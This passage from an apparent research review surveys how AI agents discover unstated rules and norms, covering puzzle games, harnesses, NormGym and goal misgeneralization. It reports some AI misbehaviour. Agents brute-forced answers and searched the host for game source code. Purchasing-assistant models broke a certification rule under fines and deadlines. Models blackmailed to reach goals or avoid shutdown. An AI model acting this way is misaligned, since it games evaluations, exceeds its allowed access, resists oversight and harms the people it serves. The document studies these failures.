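| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 68.8 | 98.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |

With the card, Opus-5 solved all five levels in each of its 40 runs. Since the control text added less than 4 points, nearly all the improvement came from knowing the rule. Opus-5 could evidently read the board and carry out a plan on these levels, but it lacked the rule.

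The card raised the score of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, by just 1 point over the control text, well within the variation between runs. The model kept failing even when given the rules, so not knowing them cannot have been its only serious problem. A designer who saw only the low score might have tried to teach it the rules, with almost no effect.

Qwen's result may partly reflect the test conditions, because all the models in this comparison played with extended reasoning switched off. On the private games, Qwen scored 6.4 with reasoning at its highest setting and 2.1 without it, so it might also have made better use of the card with longer reasoning. The stronger models' near-perfect scores cover only the small introductory boards. On later levels, planning a valid path becomes harder even for an agent that knows the rule.

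### Training on hidden rules

Ning and colleagues then used a variant of GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train Qwen3.8-27B on 22 other games. The model earned 1 point for each level it solved and 0.5 more for completing all ten training levels, and it lost 0.005 points for each response. It received no reward for stating the rule correctly.

The training helped with rules the model had never encountered. On the private games, its score rose from 2.1 to 5.4, and it solved 122 of the 1,700 levels, up from 67. It also improved by an average of 4.1 percentage points on four outside tests (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 6.2). The clearest gains were 4.8 points on deciphering invented codes and 2.3 on choosing experiments that eliminate wrong hypotheses. Rewarding only results can therefore improve how an agent handles unstated rules in general, although the model still failed over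 90% of the private levels.

Rule cards help to show what the model had learned. Ning and colleagues gave them to a version that had completed ten rounds of training:

| Qwen3.8-27B | No extra text | Control text | Rule card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| After ten rounds | 15.9 | 20.2 | 47.7 |

Training added about 8 points when the model had to find the rule and about 38 when it had the card. The biggest improvement was therefore in acting on a known rule. Discovery now held the model back, which made its problem more like that of Opus-5. The figure of 47.7 may be too low, because with the card the trained model often used up its token limit before it had written a plan. This happened in a large part of the 57% of responses that contained no plan, and the software then made a random move.

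The model also learned some of the rules specific to the training games. In one game, it completed an average of 1.2 levels before training and 6.4 after ten rounds. In a version with some new boards, its average rose from 0.8 to 5.9, so it had not just memorized solutions. After 30 rounds, however, these averages had fallen to 3.8 and 5.0. In another game, the model did slightly worse on the original boards after training than before.

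The same training did not help Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model. It kept writing long responses and held on to most of its early guesses about the rules, including many that did not help it solve anything. Ning and colleagues see this as a sign that such skills emerge only in larger models. The 9B model also solved only about half a level per private game before training, even with reasoning switched on, so training had few successes to reinforce.

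The reward itself may have made learning harder for a weak model. Each response carried a penalty of 0.005, and an episode could contain 300 responses, for a total penalty of 1.5 points. An attempt that solved one level in 250 responses would score 1 − 1.25 = −0.25. An attempt that solved nothing and used up its actions in 20 responses would score −0.1, so training would reinforce the quick failure over the partial success. This probably does not explain the 9B model's result, because its training reward did not rise, as it would have if the model had been learning to fail faster. Even so, it is a reason to check how much small penalties add up to over a whole episode.

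### Giving credit to a good guess

GRPO reinforces every response in a successful attempt equally, even one in which the model proposed a wrong rule. Ning and colleagues tried to reward good guesses more precisely. In one version, they compared attempts level by level and gave extra weight to the final, successful try at a level. In another, they also gave extra weight to any response that first proposed a rule the model still held later in the episode. The largest weight was five times the smallest before rescaling.

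Rewarding surviving guesses worked better than rewarding only the successful try, but no better than giving every response equal credit. Two training runs that rewarded surviving guesses also diverged early. On the four outside tests, rewarding surviving guesses produced an average gain of 2.7 points, compared with 4.1 for equal credit.

Ning and colleagues attribute the missed rules to the fact that a false guess can fit every level the model plays. Suppose the model guesses that the path must never touch the left edge, and none of the solutions in that game touches it. The guess fits every level, so training rewards the response that proposed it. To expose the mistake, the game would need a level whose solution runs along the left edge, or the model would have to try such a path on purpose.

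Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules*, rewarded guesses for being useful instead. Their agents worked in simulated households and similar text worlds with unstated constraints. For example, an agent could not hold two objects at once, and if it tried, the only response might be "Nothing happened". Every six steps, a second model called the thinker read the history, suggested a rule that might explain the recent failures, and proposed a new plan for the model that chose the actions.

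To train the thinker, Chen and colleagues stopped an agent once partway through each attempt at a task, let the thinker write one comment, and gave the thinker a reward of 1 if the agent then made progress. When they instead shared one reward among more than six comments, training consistently collapsed because the reward did not show which comments had helped.

The trained thinker raised the average score of the small model LLaMA3-8B from 27.8 to 46.7 out of 100, and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 40.9 to 54.3. Asking for hypotheses was not enough by itself, since the scores were only 30.3 and 45.4 with an untrained 7-billion-parameter model as the thinker.

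It is less certain that the thinker became better at discovering rules. With LLaMA3-8B, scores rose by more than 30 points in the two worlds where the thinker had trained, but by an average of only about 9 in the three others, and in one of those the score hardly changed. Part of the improvement may therefore come from knowledge of the training worlds. The comments contained a summary and a plan as well as a hypothesis, and the experiments do not separate the effects of these three parts or check whether the hypotheses were true.

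Repeated attempts are a strong alternative to the thinker where the task allows them. In a separate comparison, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.5 with the thinker and 66.3 when it kept the best of five separate attempts. The five attempts took 5 times as long as a single ordinary attempt, while the thinker took 1.4 times as long. An office assistant usually can't undo a booking and restart the day, so a method that works within one attempt would be more useful to it.

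*Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha et al., 2026) combined reflection with retries during training. One of its tasks was FrozenLake, a grid with a goal and holes to avoid. The usual symbols were replaced with arbitrary letters, so the agent had to learn from experience that C meant a hole and D a safe tile. After each attempt, the agent graded itself from 1 to 5 on skills such as recognizing holes and planning a route. It also reflected on some of its failures and tried again from the point where it had gone wrong.

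The grades divide the reward among the skills. If *R* is the reward and *g* the grade for a skill, its share is

share = *R* × (*g* − 1) ÷ (sum of *g* − 1 over all skills)

With two skills, a reward of 1 and grades of 5 and 2, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. Training then compares each skill separately across the group. The model cannot inflate its own reward, because the shares always add up to *R*. But if *R* is 0, every share is 0 whatever the grades, so a group in which every attempt gets no reward is useful for training only if a retry succeeds.

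On FrozenLake, the method scored 9.8 points higher than ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates. The confidence interval for this gain, 7.0 to 12.8 points, accounts for the choice of test boards but not for variation between training runs. Each update also took about 2.4 times as long, and Terzolo and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal training time.

### How much depends on the surrounding software

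A language model needs other software to show it the game, keep its notes and carry out its moves. Developers call this software a *harness*. Ning and colleagues tested four models on the same private games with several harnesses:

| Harness | Opus-5 | Opus-4.8 | Kimi-K3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for WITNESS | 30.6 | 22.8 | 24.6 | 6.4 |
| Standard, but with a raw grid of pixels | 30.3 | 11.0 | 8.7 | 1.0 |
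| Minimal, with a raw grid and little else | 11.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Prime-Agent, which can run code | 68.1 | 59.9 | 48.0 | 26.6 |

Replacing the text board with raw pixel values made almost no difference to Opus-5's score but cut Kimi-K3's by nearly two thirds. Much of Kimi-K3's difficulty with raw pixels lay in reading the board, so a test that used only pixels might have led someone to underestimate its ability to discover rules.

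Prime-Agent nearly doubled Kimi-K3's score and more than doubled the other models' scores, but not always by helping them discover the rules. In some runs, a program submitted one path after another until the game accepted one. Some models searched the computer for the game's rules or source code but didn't find them. Ning and colleagues recalculated the scores, excluding levels that a program had solved by such trial and error or while the model was not involved. Opus-5's score fell from 68.1 to 55.3. When they counted only moves that the model had worked out without code, its score fell to 4.4.

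That last figure is too strict as a measure of discovery, because it excludes levels where the model may have inferred the rule itself and then written a program only to find a path that satisfies it. Once one level is excluded, so is every later level in that run. The score of 55.3 is more informative, though it may include levels where a program helped find the rule.

The harness has also been central to a dispute about ARC-AGI-3, the best-known test of this kind, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The test puts agents into interactive environments without telling them the rules or the goal (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). At launch, the foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve all the environments, while the leading models scored under 1%.

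Scores rose very quickly after that. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", a setup tailored to OpenAI's models (EconoTimes, October 2026). In November, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). This result also relied on an adapter. With the standard harness, the model scored 70.3%, a figure from ARC Prize that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

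Both the model and the software contributed to GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, whereas the best models of March had scored under 1%, and the adapter added 37 points. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the score to the software, but the WITNESS results also suggest that the model matters. With Prime-Agent, Opus-5 scored 68.1 and Qwen3.8-27B only 26.6, although both had the same tools.

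GPT-6 Astra's notes offer some evidence of how it solved the ARC-AGI-3 games. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, quotes ARC Prize's observation that the model wrote a compact symbolic description of each environment, including details such as the length of each mechanism and which control operated it. Marcus, a longtime advocate of such symbolic models, was impressed but thought it was unknown how robust the ability was. GPT-6 Astra's results on the WITNESS games partly answer this question. With the standard WITNESS harness, which does not allow code, it scored 27.6 on the first five levels of the private games and solved 23% of all levels. On the public games, a rule card raised its score from 63.7 to 98.6, so even a model that did so well on ARC-AGI-3 had trouble finding some unfamiliar rules.

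## Rules enforced by penalties but never announced

When a path in WITNESS breaks the rule, the game highlights the cells where it went wrong. Feedback in an office is often vaguer. Suppose the office assistant books a room and loses a point the next day because a colleague files a complaint without giving a reason. The assistant may have taken a room that was too large, booked it too early or failed to ask the owner. Breaking the rule now lowers the reward, as it did with the rule checker, but the penalty fits many possible rules. To find the right one, the assistant has to compare the complaints against it with those against other people and with the bookings that nobody minded.

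*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can learn a rule that is enforced but never announced. A newcomer enters a simulated public place, such as a café, with five to nine other agents. It has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, and at each step it moves one cell or waits. The community has a hidden *norm*, a rule that its members enforce by penalties. If an agent breaks the norm, the move still goes through, but a red X visible to everyone appears beside that agent for one step. The newcomer earns 10 points for each goal and loses 0.1 per step, 5 per collision and 20 per violation.

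The 50 norms belong to four families:

| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave through the bottom door |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue runs one step left, then straight back from the counter |
| Allocation | 11 | Agents in orange leave by the left door, green by the bottom, blue by the right |

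The norms are arbitrary so that a language model can't succeed by recalling ordinary manners. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) calls such norms "silly rules", in contrast to important rules like speed limits, which directly benefit other people.

A language model in the café has 200 steps to learn the norm and writes down its current guess at each step. At least one other agent ignores the norm, so the model can observe violations. The prompt mentions that a norm may apply and asks the model to infer it, whereas the office assistant gets no hint that there is something to look for.

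The model then keeps its last guess through three new episodes in the café and three in an unfamiliar layout. Li and colleagues arranged these tests so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. For example, if the bottom door is forbidden, the newcomer's seat is close to it. *Joint success* means completing both goals without breaking the norm. A planning program that ignored the norm completed every task but had a joint success rate of zero.

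### A network that learned to wait

Li and colleagues also trained deep Q-networks, the kind of agent in Osei's cleaning experiment. Each network had a million steps in the café to learn a single norm. One version was a plain network (MLP), and the other (CNN) had extra layers for detecting spatial patterns. Both received the violation marks as input, but not the norm. For comparison, Li and colleagues trained the same networks without penalties. These are the results in the café, where task success gives half credit for completing one of the two goals:

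| Network | Penalties | Task success | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | No | 100.0% | 6.7% |
| MLP | Yes | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| CNN | No | 98.3% | 8.7% |
| CNN | Yes | 16.0% | 12.7% |

The penalties took away most of the networks' ability to finish the task and hardly improved their compliance. Out of 150 test episodes, joint success rose from 10 to 12 for the MLP and from 13 to 19 for the CNN. There was only one training run per norm, so chance could explain differences this small.

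The penalized networks waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they did nothing else. This resembles the inaction trap, even though finishing the task still earned a reward. The point values help to explain it. Suppose the shortest route takes 25 steps, a compliant one takes 30, and the agent avoids collisions:

| Behaviour in a 100-step episode | Reward |
|---|---|
| Completes both goals without a violation | 20 − 3 = 17 |
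| Completes both goals with one violation | 20 − 2.5 − 20 = −2.5 |
| Completes both goals with two violations | 20 − 2.5 − 40 = −22.5 |
| Waits throughout | −10 |

The penalty is large enough that complying scores highest. But an agent that hasn't found a compliant route can only compare waiting with the routes it knows, and waiting scores higher than any route with two or more violations. If agents may move only on even-numbered turns, walking straight to the goals would incur about a dozen penalties. An agent that waited through all 200 steps of a training episode would score −20. By the end of training, the MLP averaged −25.4 and the CNN averaged −20.8.

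Li and colleagues removed the violation and collision penalties together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. In a crowded café, the collision penalty alone might cause some of the waiting. Removing one penalty at a time would show the effect of each.

A stronger incentive to move didn't solve the problem. In another version with both penalties, the networks gained 6 points for each step towards the current goal and lost 6 for each step away from it. Task success rose to 39.0% for the MLP and 54.7% for the CNN, but joint success was only 8.7% and 7.3%. A 25-step route could now earn 150 extra points, so even a route with eight violations scored higher than waiting.

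The networks also lacked information they needed to follow some norms. Nearly all their joint successes came from access norms, which depend only on the cell an agent enters, and none came from procedure or coordination norms. One procedure norm forbids moving on three turns in a row, but the input recorded only the agent's last movement and these networks had no memory, so a better penalty could not have fixed the problem.

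### When penalties from others do work

Reinforcement learning agents have learned an unannounced rule from penalties in an easier setting. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues placed agents in a world with 24 colours of berry. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one colour was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, the value of every later berry fell to 1 point. The long delay made it hard for agents to connect the harm to its cause.

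In one version, eating the poisonous berry also left a mark that only other agents could see. Another agent could then hit the offender with a beam, and the offender lost 35 points while the attacker gained 15. This taboo helped the agents avoid the poison. When a harmless berry was also taboo, they learned faster and more reliably to punish and comply, probably because they got more practice at punishing.

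In this world, an agent that gave up one or two colours could still eat all the others, so it didn't have to stop acting to avoid punishment. In NormGym, by contrast, the only route the agent has learned may go through the forbidden zone or the forbidden door.

Agents can also learn more from each penalty if they treat it as information about the norm. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave each agent a classifier that learned from every agent's penalties, not just its own, to predict what the group would disapprove of. The agents also had a built-in motive to punish whatever the group punished. Groups of these agents developed norms that reduced free-riding. By contrast, the networks in NormGym could see other agents' marks, but only their own penalties changed their reward.

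### What language models learned from the sanctions

Language models did much better in NormGym, with only 200 steps to learn each norm:

| Player | Task success, café | Joint success, café | Joint success, other layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the norm stated | 99.7% | 90.7% | 88.7% |
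| Best human result for each norm | 100.0% | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Four smaller open models had joint success rates between 0 and 3.3% in the café. Stating the norm, as a rule card would, more than doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success, so its main difficulty was discovering the norm. For the human figure, fifty people tried two norms each, from a set of 25, and Li and colleagues kept only the best result for each norm. The figure therefore shows that people can solve the tasks, but it is not an average.

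The stronger models' guesses about the norm improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept breaking the norm and being penalized. Their guesses improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after compliant behaviour. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents make 173 unpenalized moves that contradicted this guess, but revised it only after being penalized itself. By contrast, most human participants said they had learned at least as much from watching others as from their own violations.

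Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely on their own violations, but the prompt design may explain part of the difference. When the newcomer broke the norm, the prompt mentioned it in words, and the model's memory kept a record. Another agent's violation appeared only as a red X in the current image. The memory listed other agents' past positions but not their past violations, so the model would soon lose the evidence of any violation it hadn't written about. A fairer comparison would record everyone's violations in the same way.

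The models also tended to guess rules that didn't exist. In Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43% of the rules were unsupported additions, and another 29% only restated the instructions. For one queueing norm, it identified the queue correctly but added an exit route and several areas to avoid. Joint success doesn't penalize such additions if the agent can still finish, so an agent can succeed by avoiding violations without identifying the norm exactly.

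### Training models to infer norms

Li and colleagues then tried to train the skill directly. They used Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, and a method similar to GRPO. They trained a separate model for each family of norms, using 33 norms in total, and tested the models on the other 17.

Each training example was a single moment from an episode, with its history. The model had to pick the norm from a list, choose an efficient action that complied with it, or judge whether another agent's move broke it. A fourth version of the task combined choosing and judging.

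| Training task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Joint success in NormGym after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the norm | 16.6% | 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choose an action | 26.0% | 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judge a move | 53.4% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Choose and judge | 39.7% | 70.2% | 13.7% |

The untrained model had no joint successes. The best result was 7 successes in 51 episodes (13.7%), so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. The gap between the exercises and the full game is clearer. The models became much better at answering questions about norms, but their guesses still hardly changed when they saw how other agents behaved and what happened to them.

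This doesn't rule out teaching the skill with reward. The model was small, and none of the exercises rewarded it for discovering a norm over a whole episode, whereas Ning and colleagues' training on hidden-rule games did.

### A norm as a price

An agent that knows exactly what a penalty is for may still break the norm if the gain is large enough. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* that this is a basic limit of training by reward, because a reward can teach a norm only as a penalty to weigh against the gain from breaking it.

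A speeding fine works like a price, and society largely accepts that a driver in enough of a hurry may choose to pay it. By contrast, if an email agent could close a deal by revealing a private message, the confidentiality norm means that closing the deal is no reason at all to reveal it, rather than a benefit to weigh against a penalty. Another norm could still justify an exception, for example if the message contained a threat to someone's safety.

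The argument runs as follows:

1. Alignment training changes an agent's policy only through the rewards it assigns to behaviour.
2. A reward can represent a norm only as a cost for breaking it. It can't remove the forbidden action from the agent's options, and the agent chooses by weighing gains against costs.
3. The agent will therefore break the norm whenever the gain exceeds the cost.
4. Agents in real use will sometimes face gains larger than any cost that training taught them.
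5. Some norms, such as confidentiality, should hold however much a violation would help the agent's task.

Baum and colleagues conclude that penalties are the wrong way to protect the norms in step 5, even if every violation incurs one.

Brennan and colleagues' model of fixed weights leads to the same conclusion as step 3. In NormGym, for example, if the only way out is a forbidden door, a penalty of 20 can keep an agent from leaving when the reward for leaving is 10, but not when it is 30.

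Suppose designers want to rank policies by several objectives. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single reward that depends on the current state and action can reproduce their ranking only if the ranking amounts to a weighted sum of the objectives. Such a reward therefore can't give one objective absolute priority over another, except in trivial cases.

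For example, suppose one agent does nothing and scores 0. Another always finishes a task worth 1 point but breaks the norm with probability ε, at a penalty of *w*. Its average score is 1 − *w*ε. If avoiding violations has absolute priority, the inactive agent should always rank higher. That requires *w* to be greater than 1/ε, so no single penalty is large enough for every possible violation rate. The penalty must exceed 1,000 if the second agent breaks the norm once in a thousand episodes, and a million if it does so once in a million.

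This supports step 2, with two qualifications. First, Skalse and Abate also show that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some reward makes that policy optimal. A penalty can therefore make full compliance the best behaviour in a particular environment, as NormGym's penalty does. Second, designers may not want absolute priority, because it ranks an agent that does nothing above a useful one that errs once in a billion episodes.

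Designers can also score violations separately from the reward, as in constrained reinforcement learning. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent that estimates future reward and future violations separately. Baum and colleagues accept that giving the norm strict priority would stop a high reward from outweighing it. They object that the same order of priority would then apply in every context, and that practical methods only approximate strict priority.

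### Do trained agents treat norms as prices?

The argument is weaker where it moves from the reward to the trained agent. Baum and colleagues concede that something like a constraint might emerge inside a network, although nothing in the reward would favour it. GRPO makes rewarded actions more likely, but it doesn't require the agent to calculate what it would gain from a violation. If asking the owner was always rewarded in training, the office assistant might keep asking out of habit, even when it needs a room for a far more important meeting. The argument shows that reward can't guarantee such behaviour, but not that training never produces it.

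Experiments with trained language models show both patterns. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The prompt required an environmentally certified supplier for large purchases. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800.

Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed the rule when the prompt didn't mention a fine. Its compliance fell to 34% when the prompt said that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, and returned to 100% when the fine was larger and an audit was likely. Okamoto and colleagues compare the drop to a study of daycare centres in which parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine. But GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash obeyed the rule every time, with or without the small fine, so they did not simply compare the expected fine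 with the saving.

When the prompt described the regulation neutrally, mentioned the small fine and included an urgent deadline, compliance fell to 9% or less in all twelve models, including these two. Adding an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked restored Qwen's compliance to 100% but GPT-OSS's only to 45%. Perhaps the models gave the rule a large but limited weight, which the deadline exceeded, or perhaps they treated urgency as a legitimate exception. A better test would keep the wording fixed and raise the saving step by step. If the models give the rule a limited weight, each should break it at some point.

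Training on written norms challenges step 1. Developers often train models on documents and examples as well as rewards. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the first two attach no penalty to a violation, so their argument about penalties doesn't cover them. They reject the related objection that putting a written rule in the prompt avoids the problem, because they think the rule is only an input and the rewards still determine how the agent responds to it.

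In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested models in fictional situations where an unethical act, such as blackmail, would help the model reach its goal or avoid a shutdown. Training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, together with stories about well-behaved AI systems, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

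Explaining the reasons for good behaviour also helped. In another experiment, examples of a model refusing to misbehave reduced the average rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

These results suggest a different explanation for some of the evidence that Baum and colleagues cite. In an earlier study, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, often after acknowledging that it was wrong. Baum and colleagues think the high gain outweighed the penalty for breaking the norm. Kutasov and colleagues instead blame the model's safety training. Nearly all of it had consisted of conversations without tools, so when the model had to act on its own, it fell back on patterns from the text it was first trained on. On this account, training had barely taught the norm for such situations, and better teaching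 could help without a higher penalty.

The improvement lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it didn't test whether the norm would survive rewards for breaking it. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent specification gaming in tasks that encourage it. A blackmail rate of 19% is also far too high for a norm that no gain can outweigh.

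For norms that must never be broken, Baum and colleagues recommend making the violation impossible. An agent without access to a file can't read it, and a booking system could reject any reservation the room's owner hasn't approved. But like a rule checker, such a barrier works only for norms the designers already know, so it wouldn't help a newcomer to an unfamiliar community.

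## Which shortcut an agent settles on

In the training office, every room's owner was also the requester's manager, so messaging the owner and messaging the manager earned the same reward. The agent still ended up with one of these habits. Which habit an agent learns depends on how often the cue and the rule coincide, how easily the agent can perceive each, what it has already learned to do, and what it did before training.

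### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was placed randomly in test levels, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

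*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent in new conditions competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. It differs from a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

The test score can hide the problem, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected 59.13% of randomly placed coins, while a simple baseline agent collected 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

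Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels. Doing so in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. The difference in reward behind this change is tiny. If an agent that only runs right picks up 60% of randomly placed coins, and 2% of levels have such a coin, it misses 0.8% of all coins and earns an average reward of 9.92 instead of 10. But in the other 98% of levels, running right and going for the coin earn the same reward, so the agent never gains by ignoring the coin.

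The exceptions don't have to cover every case. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. A similar change worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When they placed the cheese randomly within a region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. Perhaps heading for the corner still brought it close enough to the cheese that it lost little reward.

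An agent can also learn to pursue a useful step towards the goal instead of the goal itself. In another maze, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key made sense. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agent often gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

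### Colour or shape

When two cues always appear together, the agent may learn more from the one it perceives more easily. Suppose its tendency to approach an object is

*w*(colour) × *x*(colour) + *w*(shape) × *x*(shape)

where each *x* measures how strongly the feature registers in the network and each weight *w* starts at zero. Training raises each weight in proportion to its *x*, so each feature's contribution grows in proportion to *x*². If colour registers twice as strongly as shape, it ends up with 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%, of the total. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows how a moderate difference in visibility can become a large difference in behaviour.

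Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent would follow colour or shape. They trained it to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this test. The software shrank each image before passing it to the agent, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects, simplified the maze and trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so poor visibility was not the whole explanation.

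When the line in the test was green instead of red, many agents chose the line. A computer image stores red, green and blue in separate channels, and pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line from either the red or the green channel. If it relies on green, it can see a yellow gem but not a red line, so it appears to prefer colour to shape. On a black background, agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. Their preference between these two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how they chose between the yellow gem and the red line.

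Much of the apparent preference for colour thus came from an arbitrary choice of channel, which could change with the seed alone. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully competent. When cues are about equally useful and visible, a single training run is a poor predictor of what the next will learn.

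### Atari games made easier

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for shortcuts in standard Atari agents. They took agents trained only on the original games and tested them on modified versions, most of them easier, made by changing values in the games' memory. In Pong, for example, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good clue to the ball's height. Earlier work had found that agents use this clue to return the ball. In the modified version, the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent.

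These are typical scores for agents trained with three standard methods:

| Change to the game | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stops moving | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks aligned and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
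| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout: all blocks turn red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |

About 130 people also played, each practising one of 15 games before trying a modified version. Average human scores rose in 13 of the games, which supports the claim that most of the changes made the games easier.

Pong provides the clearest evidence of a shortcut, because the change removes one cue and leaves the ball visible. A paddle is also much larger than the ball, which may explain why the agents relied on it. The other failures have several possible causes. When the paddle and ball in Breakout turn red, the network may fail to recognize them. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to reach her joey but also earns points for punching monkeys. An agent that ignored the joey to punch monkeys may have been following the reward accurately, and the change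 then removed its source of points.

The agents also failed in different ways. In a version of Freeway with the cars stopped at the edge, PPO's score rose from 31 to 39, while IMPALA's fell from 33 to 11. IMPALA was the most robust method, but it still lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games that people had tried. The paper describes PPO's network in two incompatible ways, so it is unclear whether IMPALA did better because it used a different network.

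Colour changes barely affected agents that were given a list of objects instead of pixels. One such method, which chooses actions with small decision trees, lost less than 30% of its performance in 9 of the 15 games. Most changes to how a game worked still caused large drops for object-based agents, so better perception can remove one cue that agents use as a shortcut while leaving others in place.

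### Tags that trigger a search

The same thing can happen when a language model chooses which tool to use. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 500 factual questions and 500 maths questions. The model could search the web or run Python code, and it earned 1 point for a correct final answer, regardless of how it used the tools.

In each training run, Yang and colleagues added one irrelevant cue to all the factual questions and none of the maths questions. The three cues were a line resembling a web-index label, a tag reading "reference", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. They then gave the trained model new maths questions, each once with the cue and once without. The training questions came from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a separate set of school maths problems.

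| Cue | DeepMath, searches with / without cue | Difference | GSM8K, searches with / without cue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6% / 2.7% | +19.9 | 40.1% / 0.9% | +39.2 |
| Answer-tag instruction | 23.4% / 1.7% | +21.7 | 9.5% / 0.0% | +9.5 |
| Reference tag | 9.5% / 1.8% | +7.7 | 21.3% / 1.2% | +20.1 |

The cues changed the search rate by less than 2 points before training and after training without cues, so the model had learned the association from the training data. This could happen because when a search leads to a correct answer, the GRPO update makes searching more likely in response to the whole prompt, including the cue.

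An outcome-only score can miss this habit, because the model can ignore useless search results and still solve the problem. With the web-index label, it searched on 40.1% of the GSM8K questions, but its accuracy was only 1.4 points lower than without the label. The answer-tag instruction lowered accuracy by 11.8 points, but the model searched on only 9.5% of questions, so the instruction must also have affected it in some way other than through searches.

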